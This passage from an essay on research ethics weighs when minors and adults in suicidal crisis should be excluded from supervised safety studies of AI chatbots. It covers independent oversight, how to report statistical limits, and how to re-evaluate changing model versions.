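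Adults in crisis are even harder to keep out. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move toward a crisis and back within one conversation. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the best predictors of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to that history. If a company barred adults once they disclosed suicidal thoughts, it would cut them off when they most needed a good reply, and others would learn not to disclose theirs.

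Exclusion could also deprive people of help, although the evidence of benefit is mixed. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites an analysis of 15 randomized trials in which chatbots reduced depressive symptoms and distress, with moderate effect sizes of 0.6 to 0.7. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites another analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. A few weeks of relief may still matter to someone waiting for a therapist, but neither analysis shows that a general-purpose chatbot helps a suicidal 15-year-old.

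A temporary pause for users known to be minors is therefore reasonable when a product has failed serious tests, especially if the pause covers only the features that failed. Further testing is still necessary because some minors and adults in crisis will still use the product. Adult testers can continue the tests throughout the pause with simulated users and posed accounts.

### Objections to the studies

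Participants in these studies would take a risk while the company gained a product it could sell more easily. Some people in crisis already use chatbots with nobody on call, and for them a supervised study may be safer than ordinary use. But someone who would otherwise have called a friend might be worse off in the study. A lab should therefore begin with people who already talk to chatbots about their mental health, and should pay to treat anyone the study harms.

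The company also should not run the study alone. Golden and Aboujaoude propose rules for an international evaluation body that would suit these studies too. Under those rules, companies would pay into a common fund, could not evaluate their own or competing products, and could not veto the publication of results. Studies that put children at more than minimal risk would usually need to offer them a prospect of benefit, which a safety test of a general chatbot may not do.

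A study could also make people feel safer than they should. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that gaps in benchmarks "create a false sense of security", and compare this to testing a treatment on healthy people and assuming it is safe for patients with several illnesses. A clinical study might mislead people more than a benchmark does, because it sounds more thorough. An advertisement could claim "no serious failures" even though the true rate might be as high as 0.37% and clinicians had been on call throughout. The lab should publish that upper limit, the level of supervision and the number of people it turned away next to the result. Some parents will still read only the headline, but without a study they might assume that such a popular product had passed one.

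AI models also change faster than researchers can finish trials, which already makes the research record hard to use. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed-source models without giving enough information to identify the version. Golden and Aboujaoude want every evaluation tied to a documented version and date, with a new evaluation when the model changes.

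A lab does not need to repeat every step for each update. It can extrapolate from the old version to the new one, as drug developers do from adults to children. It would rerun the simulated and posed tests on every version and have clinicians compare the replies. If the new model responded to crises nearly the same way, the earlier results with participants would still be useful. If it asked about suicidal thoughts much less often, or had started discussing its own feelings, the lab would return to supervised conversations.

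*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes adaptive platform trials, which can add and drop treatments without restarting the trial. If the ethics committee agreed, a lab could keep the same clinicians, procedures and ethics approval and add new versions of the AI system as they arrived. This would save months of preparation, though it could not speed up an outcome that takes six months to appear. If an update fixed a dangerous fault, the lab should release it once it had passed the quick tests.

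### When exclusion remains right

Researchers should never give people replies they expect to worsen an illness, but they can study such replies with simulated users or in records of past conversations. They should not let vulnerable people use an unreleased model until it has passed the earlier tests. A person in immediate danger needs care before anyone asks for consent, and may be able to join a study later.

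Exclusion is also right when a study is too small to answer its question. Twenty suicidal teenagers could help a lab learn whether its crisis messages are clear. But using the same 20 to measure suicide attempts would expose them to risk and yield almost no information, because even if none attempted suicide, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The lab should find partners and recruit more people, or not run the study.

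A diagnosis alone is a weaker reason to exclude someone. Terabot's developers designed it for patients with schizophrenia in rehabilitation wards, where staff were nearby, and they moved on to a clinical phase. A lab that leaves out everyone with psychosis should explain which risk it could not control, report how many people it turned away, and say what evidence would lead it to admit them. It should still include simulated users with psychosis in its tests.
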